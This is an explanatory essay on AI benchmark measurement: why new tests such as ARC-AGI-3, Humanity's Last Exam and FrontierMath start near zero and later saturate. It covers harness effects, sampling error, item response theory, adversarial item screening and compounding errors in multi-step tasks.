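# Why new AI benchmarks start with near-zero scores and how they saturate

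## What a benchmark score shows at the bottom and top of its range

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to grade models, compare them, and track progress over time. On many recent benchmarks, the best models scored close to zero at release, and within a year or two some model solved nearly everything.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. It consists of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest-scoring of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the test conditions the foundation applies to every company's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

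Scores on these games rose 125-fold in half a year. The models probably improved a great deal, but the ratio means very little, because scores near zero and near 100% behave differently from scores in between.

### From answers to a percentage

Suppose a test has 100 short questions, called items. Each item has an answer key, which is a reference answer or, for a programming task, a set of checks that working code must pass. A grader (a person, a script, often another model) marks each output against the key, and a model with 30 right answers scores 30%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides every evaluation into three steps: choosing the items, scoring each one, and combining the item scores, usually by a plain average. A designer can change the same model's final score at any of these steps. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, gives credit according to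 how few moves a model needs compared with people, so Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% does not mean that it finished one game in 200.

Blind guessing can earn a score above zero on a multiple-choice benchmark. If a test has 100 items with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right, so the chance level is 25% and a score of 27% is almost no evidence of ability. With free-form answers, the chance level is close to zero. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions from subject experts, mixes the two formats. Multiple-choice items with at least five options make up 24% of it, so blind guessing on those could earn up to about 5% overall. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A likely reason a model can score below a guesser is that they admitted a multiple-choice item only if the models they tried it on did worse, on average, than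 chance.

Models also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Pass@1 is the share of items that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. When scores are near zero, pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. On a 100-item test, a model with a 2% chance of solving each item on each attempt has a pass@1 of about 2%, a pass@10 of about 18% and a pass@50 of about 64%. A model that always solves the same two items and no others scores 2% however many attempts it gets. A reported score of 2% could come from either model, though the first is plainly closer to solving the test.

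### The harness and the human baseline

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its attempts. Memory had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

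OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize has since found a gap in the same direction. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on a second harness with memory features that OpenAI designed for the model. ARC Prize defends the minimal version because it tests all providers' models under the same conditions, which is a good argument for using it to compare models. Mixing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had itself printed, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both from the Standard harness.

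A hand-built harness for particular games can have an even larger effect, but not reliably. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that with a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game and stayed at 0.0% on another.

A human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions, also needs careful reading. ARC Prize (2026) announced ARC-AGI-3 with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people beat each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public, typically about ten per game, each with one attempt. On two of the public games, only 2 of 12 and 2 of 14 players reached the end. Across all 25 public games, the counts in the post's table add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated from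 the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% under the benchmark's own rule. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 48% would match the average tester, though the launch line would lead a reader to think it was well below human level.

### Sampling error

With the harness and the number of attempts fixed, a score is still an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the author could have written. Another 100 items from the pool would give a somewhat different score, and the typical size of that difference is the standard error:

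standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. For a score of 50 out of 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 40% to 60%, so two models that score 48% and 55% may well be equally able.

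Miller recommends comparing models item by item, which reduces the error because models tend to find the same items hard. Asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces it, but in his worked example this removes at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Related items increase the error. The reading test DROP has many questions about each passage, and its correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reports that in one public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

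The usual standard error formula fails at the ends of the scale. It gives a model with no right answers a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that remains reliable near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7% for a score of 0 out of 100, and 0.2% to 5.4% for 1 out of 100. A model that scores zero on a 100-question test could therefore still be capable of solving one such question in thirty.

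### Why both ends separate models poorly

Those intervals are narrower than the one around 50%, which may look like a point in favour of low scores. It is not, because near the ends the differences between models shrink faster than the error does. Hofmann and colleagues work with item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, which makes this exact. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a (how steeply success rises with ability). The probability of a right answer is

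p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information that the item yields about the model's ability is a²p(1 − p). This is greatest at p = 1/2, where ability matches difficulty. At p = 0.02 it has fallen to about a thirteenth of that.

The effect is easy to see on the 100-item test. Let all items be equally difficult, set a = 1, and compare two models whose abilities differ by one unit. The distance between their scores depends heavily on where the weaker one stands:

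| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 73% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 92% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 98% | 1.2 |

Analysts usually treat a difference between two scores as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. The same difference in ability easily meets that threshold in the middle of the range but falls short of it at both ends. Real tests mix easy and hard items, which weakens this pattern but doesn't remove it. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated testing a model during training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the most informative items were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end.

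The floor is the lowest part of the scale, where scores are near zero or near chance and the differences are mostly noise. A standard sign test compares two models using only the items that one solves and the other misses. On a 100-item benchmark, a model needs six right answers for this test to distinguish it from a model with none at the 5% level. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which describes the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, generally does not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, and its results support this. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, at the settings tested, scored 53.0% and 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. A program from 2020 scored lower than o1-pro on ARC-AGI-1 (17.0% to 23.3%) but higher on ARC-AGI-2 (1.6% to 0.9%).

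The release scores of ARC-AGI-3 changed in a similar way. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the first published figures: 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. ARC Prize then made its human baseline more lenient. In the April version of the paper, Opus leads with 0.50%, followed by Gemini at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%, so the order of the three models in March was not very reliable. A more lenient baseline cannot by itself lower a score, so something else must have changed for GPT-5.4.

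The ceiling is the highest score that a perfect solver could reach. If 5 of a benchmark's 100 answer keys are wrong, the ceiling is 95%, and a model at 94% has almost no room left to show that it is better than a model at 92%. Scores also bunch together near the ceiling, as Astra's do on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI offers the model at six levels of reasoning effort, and on the Standard harness their scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the harness with OpenAI's memory features, all six score between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the maximum setting scores slightly below the third-highest setting. Scores this close to the ceiling can't show whether effort matters less once the model can remember its earlier reasoning, or matters as much as before but the games are too easy to reveal it.

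### Saturation, stagnation and the search for harder items

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, build their definitions on this loss of separation. Saturation is the state in which the top models score near the ceiling and an evaluator can no longer tell them apart. Stagnation is the state in which the top models are just as hard to tell apart although they are far below the ceiling. If five models score between 92% and 94% on the invented test, with its ceiling of 95%, it is saturated; if they all score between 1% and 3%, it has stagnated. Matching people is a separate matter, since models that have all passed the human baseline may still differ measurably from one another. (Akhtar and colleagues also turn the idea into a numerical index.)

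A stagnated benchmark can start to show progress again. Four leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release, and later OpenAI models scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. A saturated benchmark cannot show further progress unless someone changes its items or its scoring. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects that was a common yardstick for some years, is saturated. Phan and colleagues say they built Humanity's Last Exam because the leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, which left too little room to measure further progress.

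Designers in this position look for harder items. By the arithmetic above, a new test would be most informative if current models scored about 50% on it. But models improve quickly, and a test that starts at 50% reaches its ceiling sooner than one that starts at 5%, so designers have reason to choose a lower starting score and give up some precision at first for a longer useful life. An easy way to do this is to try each candidate item on existing models and keep the ones they get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam was built this way. Its first scores ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they are low partly by design.

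A low first score can thus reflect the limits of the models, the way the designers picked the items, or both. Separating these causes requires knowing how the designers chose hard items and what a first score of 0.5% or 5% means given that choice. Measuring the later rise in scores is also a problem, because the scale compresses differences at both ends.

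## Screening questions against existing models

Adversarial selection means keeping an item in a benchmark because one or more existing models, called screening models, fail it. A designer can run the screening models on items that are already written, have people write items while a model answers them, or require experts to test their items on the models before review. The effect on the first scores depends on which models the designer uses, how many tries they get, and whether writers may revise an item that a model has solved.

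### Filtering a finished pool

The simplest filter deletes whatever a model gets right. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) used this method to build ImageNet-A, a set of photographs. The researchers collected images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran them through ResNet-50 classifiers, image-recognition networks chosen because they were widely used. They deleted every image that the classifiers labelled correctly, and any image for which either classifier put more than 15% probability on the right label. The second rule removes images that a slightly different classifier would probably have got right.

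This kind of filter needs a large pool of candidates. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same procedure and reports that some object classes would have had no images left after the first round if the designers had started from the original ImageNet test set. They ended with 7,500 images.

TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, is only partly screened. Its designers wrote many questions, put them to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that 437 questions survived this filter. The designers then wrote another 380, using the surviving questions as inspiration, and did not filter them. Anyone can score the two sets separately to see whether a result depends on the filter.

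AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes items whose answers a very simple program can predict from statistical patterns in the wording, whether or not a full-sized model would solve them. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues designed it in *WinoGrande* (2019) to address a problem with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written pronoun puzzles. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must decide what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer, and the two versions are called twins. Language models had reached about 90% on a variant of the challenge, and Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that some of this came from word association. If a puzzle says that lions ate zebras because "they" are predators, a model can answer correctly just by associating "predators" with "lions".

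They paid crowd workers to write 77,000 new questions of this type, each with two possible answers. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 passed. The researchers then spent 6,000 of these on adapting RoBERTa, a language model of the time, to the task, and threw those 6,000 away. They used the adapted model to convert each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. AFLite works on the embeddings:

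1. Pick 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is, to predict the right answer from the embedding.
2. Let it predict the answers to all the other items.
3. Do this 64 times with a new random split each time.
4. Give each item a predictability score: the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of predictions.
5. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, counting only items that score at least 0.75.
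6. Repeat from the start on the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 500 items reach 0.75 or fewer than 10,000 remain.

The repeated splits ensure that no classifier predicts an item it has trained on. In the first pass, each item gets about 50 predictions, and about 38 must be correct for the item to be at risk of removal. Guessing would get about 25 right. The score is noisier by the end, when each item gets only about a dozen predictions because 10,000 of the roughly 12,000 remaining items are used for training each time.

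AFLite kept 12,282 WinoGrande items, roughly a quarter of its input. One pair it removed is about a monkey that loves balls and ignores blocks because "he found them exciting" (or "dull"). The positive word goes with the thing the monkey loves, and the negative word with the thing it ignores. No single word gives the answer away, so a filter based on word counts would have missed the pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far apart the embeddings of the two answer classes were. It fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after AFLite, but only to 2.51 when they deleted items at random.

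*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) investigates whether AFLite removes shortcuts or just easy questions. It defines the ideal result as the subset, of at least a given size, on which the best classifier of a chosen type does worst. There are far too many subsets to search, so AFLite approximates this result by repeatedly removing the most predictable items. In one experiment, the researchers planted a giveaway in 75% of an artificial dataset, and AFLite removed many of the items that contained it.

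A second experiment is more convincing to my mind than the first would be alone, because it used real text.

"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" compares RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, with RoBERTa trained on the third that the AFLite filter kept. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial overlap, the model trained on the filtered third scored higher in all three categories (94.1% against 88.4%, 46.3% against 28.2%, and 38.5% against 21.7%). On most of the paper's other tests the difference was small, and on some the model trained on filtered data did slightly worse. So at least some of the examples AFLite removed had led the model to rely on a shortcut.

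AFLite's settings are a matter of judgement. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applies AFLite to questions about the order of events, uses 20 splits and a threshold of 0.8. Filtering a benchmark with AFLite therefore does not guarantee a particular level of difficulty.

AFLite also somewhat weakened WinoGrande. It evaluates items one at a time, so it often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. Either figure is a real loss because twins themselves protect against shortcuts. A model that relies on the words the two sentences share will give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

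When WinoGrande was released, the best model scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people and 50% for guessing. Its filtering algorithm, AFLite, had removed questions that a linear classifier could answer, but a full model trained on about 40,000 examples could do much more than a linear classifier. A designer who wants very low initial scores has to screen questions against strong models directly.

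### Writing items while a model answers

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave question writers a strong model to test their questions against. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each crowd worker received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify.

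The model answered immediately, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was wrong, the worker stopped. If it was right, the worker wrote another statement, up to a limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker correctly wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model chose "neither".

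A wrong answer from the model could also mean that the worker had the label wrong. Two other people therefore checked each apparent success, with a third to break ties, and the researchers discarded the item if the disagreement persisted. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed success. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again:

| Round | Model that workers had to fool | Mean tries | Model apparently wrong | Confirmed by checkers |
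|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT-Large model | 3.4 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 1 | 6.4 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 6.4 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

The last two columns are shares of all statements workers wrote. In rounds 2 and 3, the checkers confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. Without the checkers, a large part of the test would have had doubtful labels, making the model's score misleadingly low.

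The test sets contain only confirmed failures, so the BERT model scores exactly 0% on the first round's test set. From the second round on, the researchers picked one of several models at random for each turn, so that a worker could not keep exploiting one model's peculiarities. They also reserved some workers for the test set alone, so that a model could not do well by learning those workers' writing habits from the rest of the data.

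Question writers adapt to the model they are testing against. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that they will try many kinds of reasoning and then settle on those that the current model finds especially difficult. If the model is bad with numbers, the round will contain many questions about numbers, and a successor trained on that round should do better on them. The mix of topics in such a test therefore partly reflects one model's weaknesses.

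*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform with four starting tasks, including Adversarial NLI. Writers could see the model's probabilities and which words had most affected its prediction. For a new round of Adversarial NLI, the platform used two models with different architectures. On the sentiment task, which asks whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than those who wrote from scratch. *Dynatask* (2022) opened the platform to any task.

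Kiela and colleagues warn that writers may concentrate on one flaw until a new model loses abilities that earlier rounds had tested, so they recommend scoring models on all the old rounds as well as the latest. They also advise adding items that were not written to fool a model, since a test made only of adversarial items can drift far from ordinary language. They acknowledge that they cannot account for models that do not exist yet ("Obviously, we can't"). They hope that a varied group of good current models is a reasonable stand-in, but admit that nothing guarantees it.

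The method is also expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of Adversarial NLI at about $1.00 per item, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two earlier datasets of the same type. The cost rises as models improve, because fewer attempts to fool them succeed. The researchers argue that the expense may be worth it if the benchmark lasts longer, and they expected expert linguists would have to take over from crowd workers.

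### Screening expert submissions: Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organized Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and invited questions from academics and other specialists. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed. The fullest account is the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

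The organizers offered contributors $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total prize pool of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Each question needed a full solution and either a short answer that a program could check or at least five options to choose from. The organizers ruled out questions that a web search would answer.

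Before a contributor could submit a question, the platform tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the answer key. A short-answer question qualified only if all the models failed, while a multiple-choice question qualified if no more than one model got it right.

The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. Suppose the six models guess independently and at random on a question with five options. There is a 74% chance that at least one will be right, so a rule requiring all six to fail would throw out most such questions. Allowing one correct answer keeps about 66% of them.

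The main text of the *Nature* paper instead gives the rule mentioned earlier, an average score below chance. The two rules agree for a five-option question without an image, since one correct answer from six models is 17% and chance is 20%. But only four models answered questions with images, so one correct answer to a five-option question is 25%, which is above chance. That question would pass under the Methods rule but not under the main text's. The Methods rule is more specific, and contributors were told to follow it.

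The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. The log presumably includes many attempts by contributors who changed a question and tried it again, so the other 57,000 attempts were not necessarily separate questions that the models could answer.

The 13,000 questions then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. Phan and colleagues explain in the preprint that the models' failure was not enough, because a question can defeat a model without testing advanced knowledge. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent comments to its author, much as in academic peer review. Reviewers had to repair the formatting of formulas and turn images into text where possible. According to the guidelines, models often answer correctly after such repairs, so some of their failures were superficial.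 Reviewers also had to check that the model's answer was actually wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct answers.

About 6,000 candidates remained after this stage. For the second round, the organizers chose the most careful first-round reviewers to score the questions again, with access to the earlier comments. The scoring guide had a category for easy questions that models happened to get wrong. It also covered questions that were hard only because the models had no calculator and could not run code. The organizers or these reviewers then approved each question in the final set. A review took three to five minutes on average, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so some answer keys could be wrong.

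The public set had 3,000 questions in the first preprint and has 2,500 in the *Nature* version. Between the two versions, the organizers paid people to report errors and looked for questions that models could answer only with web search, then removed those that were easy to find online. They also keep a private set. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

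### Which models, and how many

Screening against one model takes little work and leaves a clear record of which model each question was screened against, but it makes the test unfair to that model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) makes this point about TruthfulQA, where GPT-3's low score is partly a result of the filter. Rankings that include the screening model are therefore suspect, and those that include its close relatives may be too. OpenAI accepted this disadvantage for its own product when it built SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that they collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4's responses.

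A single screening model can also become unavailable. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) aimed to test whether models had learned TruthfulQA's public questions by writing new, equivalent ones. Replicating the whole benchmark would have required the version of GPT-3 that had filtered the original, which OpenAI no longer offered, so the paper replicated only the unscreened questions. Designers who expect to extend a benchmark should prefer a screening model whose weights they can store.

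Screening with several models spreads the disadvantage among them, but the effect on scores depends on how the designer combines them. In rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, one model, picked at random, had to answer an item incorrectly. In HLE, every screening model had to fail a short-answer item. If each of six models has an even chance of solving an item and their errors are independent, the item passes the Adversarial NLI screen half the time and the HLE screen only 1.6% of the time. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the gap is smaller in practice, but requiring every model to fail is still far stricter and pushes first scores much lower.

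Screening models can also be numerous without being varied. OpenAI made four of the six that screened HLE's text questions, so a question that exploited a weakness common to OpenAI's models only had to stump the other two. *Natural Adversarial Examples* gives some reason not to worry too much about this, since the images that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled models that weren't used in the screening. Experiments are needed to show how far that holds for language models.

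### How many attempts, and who may revise

A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a question may pass screening by chance even if models can sometimes solve it. Suppose each of six models has a 10% chance of solving a short-answer question, which passes only if every attempt fails. It passes 53% of the time with one attempt per model and 8% of the time with four. Using one attempt takes less compute and keeps questions that current models can sometimes solve, which are useful for telling those models apart. Using more attempts removes more of these questions, so initial scores are closer to zero.

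When HLE's organizers scored models on the finished set, some of the screening models correctly answered questions that they, or similar models, had failed before. Deleting these questions would have lowered the scores further, but the organizers kept them as a natural part of the dataset.

Giving models more attempts at each question takes more computing and also removes sound questions that a model can occasionally solve. It hardly ever removes a question with a wrong answer key, because a model that finds the true answer is still marked as failing. Stricter screening therefore makes the designer more dependent on human checks of the keys.

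Screening was easier for ImageNet-A. A fixed image classifier gives the same output every time and reports a probability for each label, so applying the 15% limit in one run served the same purpose as repeated attempts with a language model. AFLite's 64 classifiers also amount to many attempts, but an item is at risk of removal only if a high proportion of the predictions for it are correct, so one lucky guess isn't enough.

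Letting experts revise a question until the models fail makes better use of their scarce time than filtering finished questions. A writer who sees a model reach the right answer by bad reasoning can change the question to prevent this, and HLE encouraged contributors to do so, for instance by adding answer options. Writers also learn which questions are hard for the models, which they can't learn from a filter applied after they finish.

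But every resubmission is another chance to pass by luck. The question with a 53% chance of passing has a 90% chance if its author can submit it three times with trivial changes that make it no harder. Prize money gives authors a reason to keep trying. Adversarial NLI limited this by capping tries at five or ten and using independent checkers. Another cheap safeguard would be to rerun the screening models several times on the final wording. A designer who does that should publish the number of revisions and attempts along with the models' names, since a first score of 3% means something different after one try than after twenty.

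## Making tasks hard without screening against models

A benchmark can start near zero even if its designers never dropped an item because a model solved it. They can choose questions based on how people perform on them, chain many steps into one task, or grade so strictly that one mistake forfeits all credit. Many designers who use these methods have also consulted models or older programs during development, which changes what the first scores mean.

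### Questions for experts

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

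The rule for selecting GPQA Diamond questions considers only people's answers, and the first model score was already above chance. GPT-4 got 39%, while guessing earns 25%. The gap is about four standard errors, so the test could detect some ability from the start. Part of the 39% is luck, since a model that knew 19% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score.

Requiring experts to succeed also guards against errors in the answer key, which screening against models doesn't do. A question with a wrong key could get into Diamond only if two specialists gave the same wrong answer. The drawback is that choosing questions experts got right raises the expert score, so the 65% human baseline, which comes from the wider collection, understates how well experts would do on Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives that 65% on the same page as GPT-6 Astra's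 96.3%, but the difference between them overstates the model's lead over experts.

Scores on FrontierMath started much lower. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark for the research institute Epoch AI in *FrontierMath*, describing a set of problems that take specialist mathematicians hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Each problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a program could check. Reviewers looked for shortcuts and aimed to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. None of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems, although they had ample time to think and could run Python code.

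The FrontierMath announcement describes no screening against models, so the benchmark is fairly good evidence that hard problems can produce near-zero starting scores without such screening. However, its creators presumably had some idea of what models could do in 2024, and that may have informally guided their choices.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* grades problems by difficulty for people. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. After a large correction of errors in June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports 338 problems across the four tiers, 295 of them in the first three.

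Models did influence the writing of Tier 4. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the earlier questions by April 2025, and mathematicians writing for the new tier could earn $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Unlike a filter, a reward doesn't by itself remove the problems that the model solves. But it gives authors the same motive as the prizes in Humanity's Last Exam, and it puts o4-mini at a disadvantage on the finished test.

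How hard professors find a problem is also a weak guide to how long AI will take to solve it. Epoch AI suggested that some Tier 4 problems might defeat AI for decades. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that, in a test run by Epoch AI, a system built to assist mathematicians solved 23 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems. The hardest few may still last that long, but the result makes "decades" look like a guess.

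### Puzzles for everyone

ARC-AGI-2 is meant to contain tasks that ordinary people can do and machines can't. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many tasks combine several rules. In one, the solver crops the picture to a frame, rescales the coloured shapes and fits them into holes of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver must place them in order.

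*ARC-AGI-2* reports that 407 members of the public made 13,405 attempts at the test grids and solved 62%. A task could advance only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two tries. After further checks, every task in the benchmark had been solved by two non-experts. The designers also divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public and private sets differed by at most one percentage point.

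ARC Prize did screen ARC-AGI-2's evaluation tasks against older programs, removing every task that entrants in a 2020 contest had solved. The best individual entry in that contest solved only 20% of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly through brute-force search. This removal probably helps to explain why the 2020 program mentioned earlier did so much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. It explains the similar drop for OpenAI's o3 much less well, because the paper describes no screening against language models, so o3's low score is better evidence of a missing ability than the 2020 program's.

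For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The designers screened the games against random play. *ARC-AGI-3* sets the threshold for acceptance at no more than one completed level in 10,000 random tries, though the designers tolerated some lucky wins on the opening level, which serves as a tutorial. Tests of AI systems on preview games also informed the design, but the paper describes no step in production that removes a game because a language model beat it.

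The requirement that two of about ten testers finish each game is lenient. If only one person in five could finish a game, there would be a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it. Even a game that one person in ten could finish would pass about a quarter of the time. The studio tested 414 candidates and published 135, so some games probably qualified because they happened to get good players. The same kind of luck can let a question through a screen against models, but here it makes the games look easier for people than they are.

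"Hard for AI, easy for people" is a claim about two populations, and both can change. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric for it, AdvScore. Models can fail a question because it is confusing or impossible, so their failure alone does not earn a good score. AdvScore accounts for the differing abilities of both people and models, and identifies poor examples. Sung and colleagues applied it to 9,347 human responses and the predictions of ten language models to track how models improved between 2020 and 2024. A dataset that was adversarial in 2020 may no longer have been by 2024, even if its questions stayed the same.

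Whether a benchmark is hard for models but answerable by people depends as much on which people are tested as on the date. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, far below the experts' 65% on the wider collection but already above the non-experts' 34%. GPQA only ever met that description when models were compared with specialists, not with skilled people from other fields.

### How errors compound in long tasks

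Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with p × p × p, and so on. The chance of completing the task is

P = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
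| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

If a task requires every step to be right and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete only about 1% of 20-step tasks. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy per step halves the error rate and roughly triples the score, from 12% to 36%. So a designer can build a benchmark with near-zero scores from steps that models usually get right, just by making the tasks long enough. Steady improvement in accuracy per step will then raise scores slowly at first and faster later.

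Real tasks violate the formula's assumptions that every step is equally hard and every error is fatal. Suppose a model always succeeds at every step in half of the 20-step tasks, and has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step in the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 90%, but it completes 51% of the tasks instead of 12%. Errors clustered in a few tasks cause fewer tasks to fail than the same number of errors spread evenly. A model can also complete more tasks by correcting its errors. If it succeeds at 90% of steps and notices and repairs half its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 95%, and it completes 36% of the tasks. A benchmark score therefore gives at best a rough estimate of reliability per step.

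*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) deliberately compounds the chance of error. Each of its 30 scored problems combines two to thirteen subproblems from areas such as mathematics, coding and web search, and the final answer depends on all of them. Some subproblems are easy, such as calculating how many days a well-known person lived, but a model can still get this wrong by leaving out leap years. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, solved 43.3% of the problems. That score would correspond to 66% success per subproblem if every problem had two subproblems, or 94% if every problem had thirteen.

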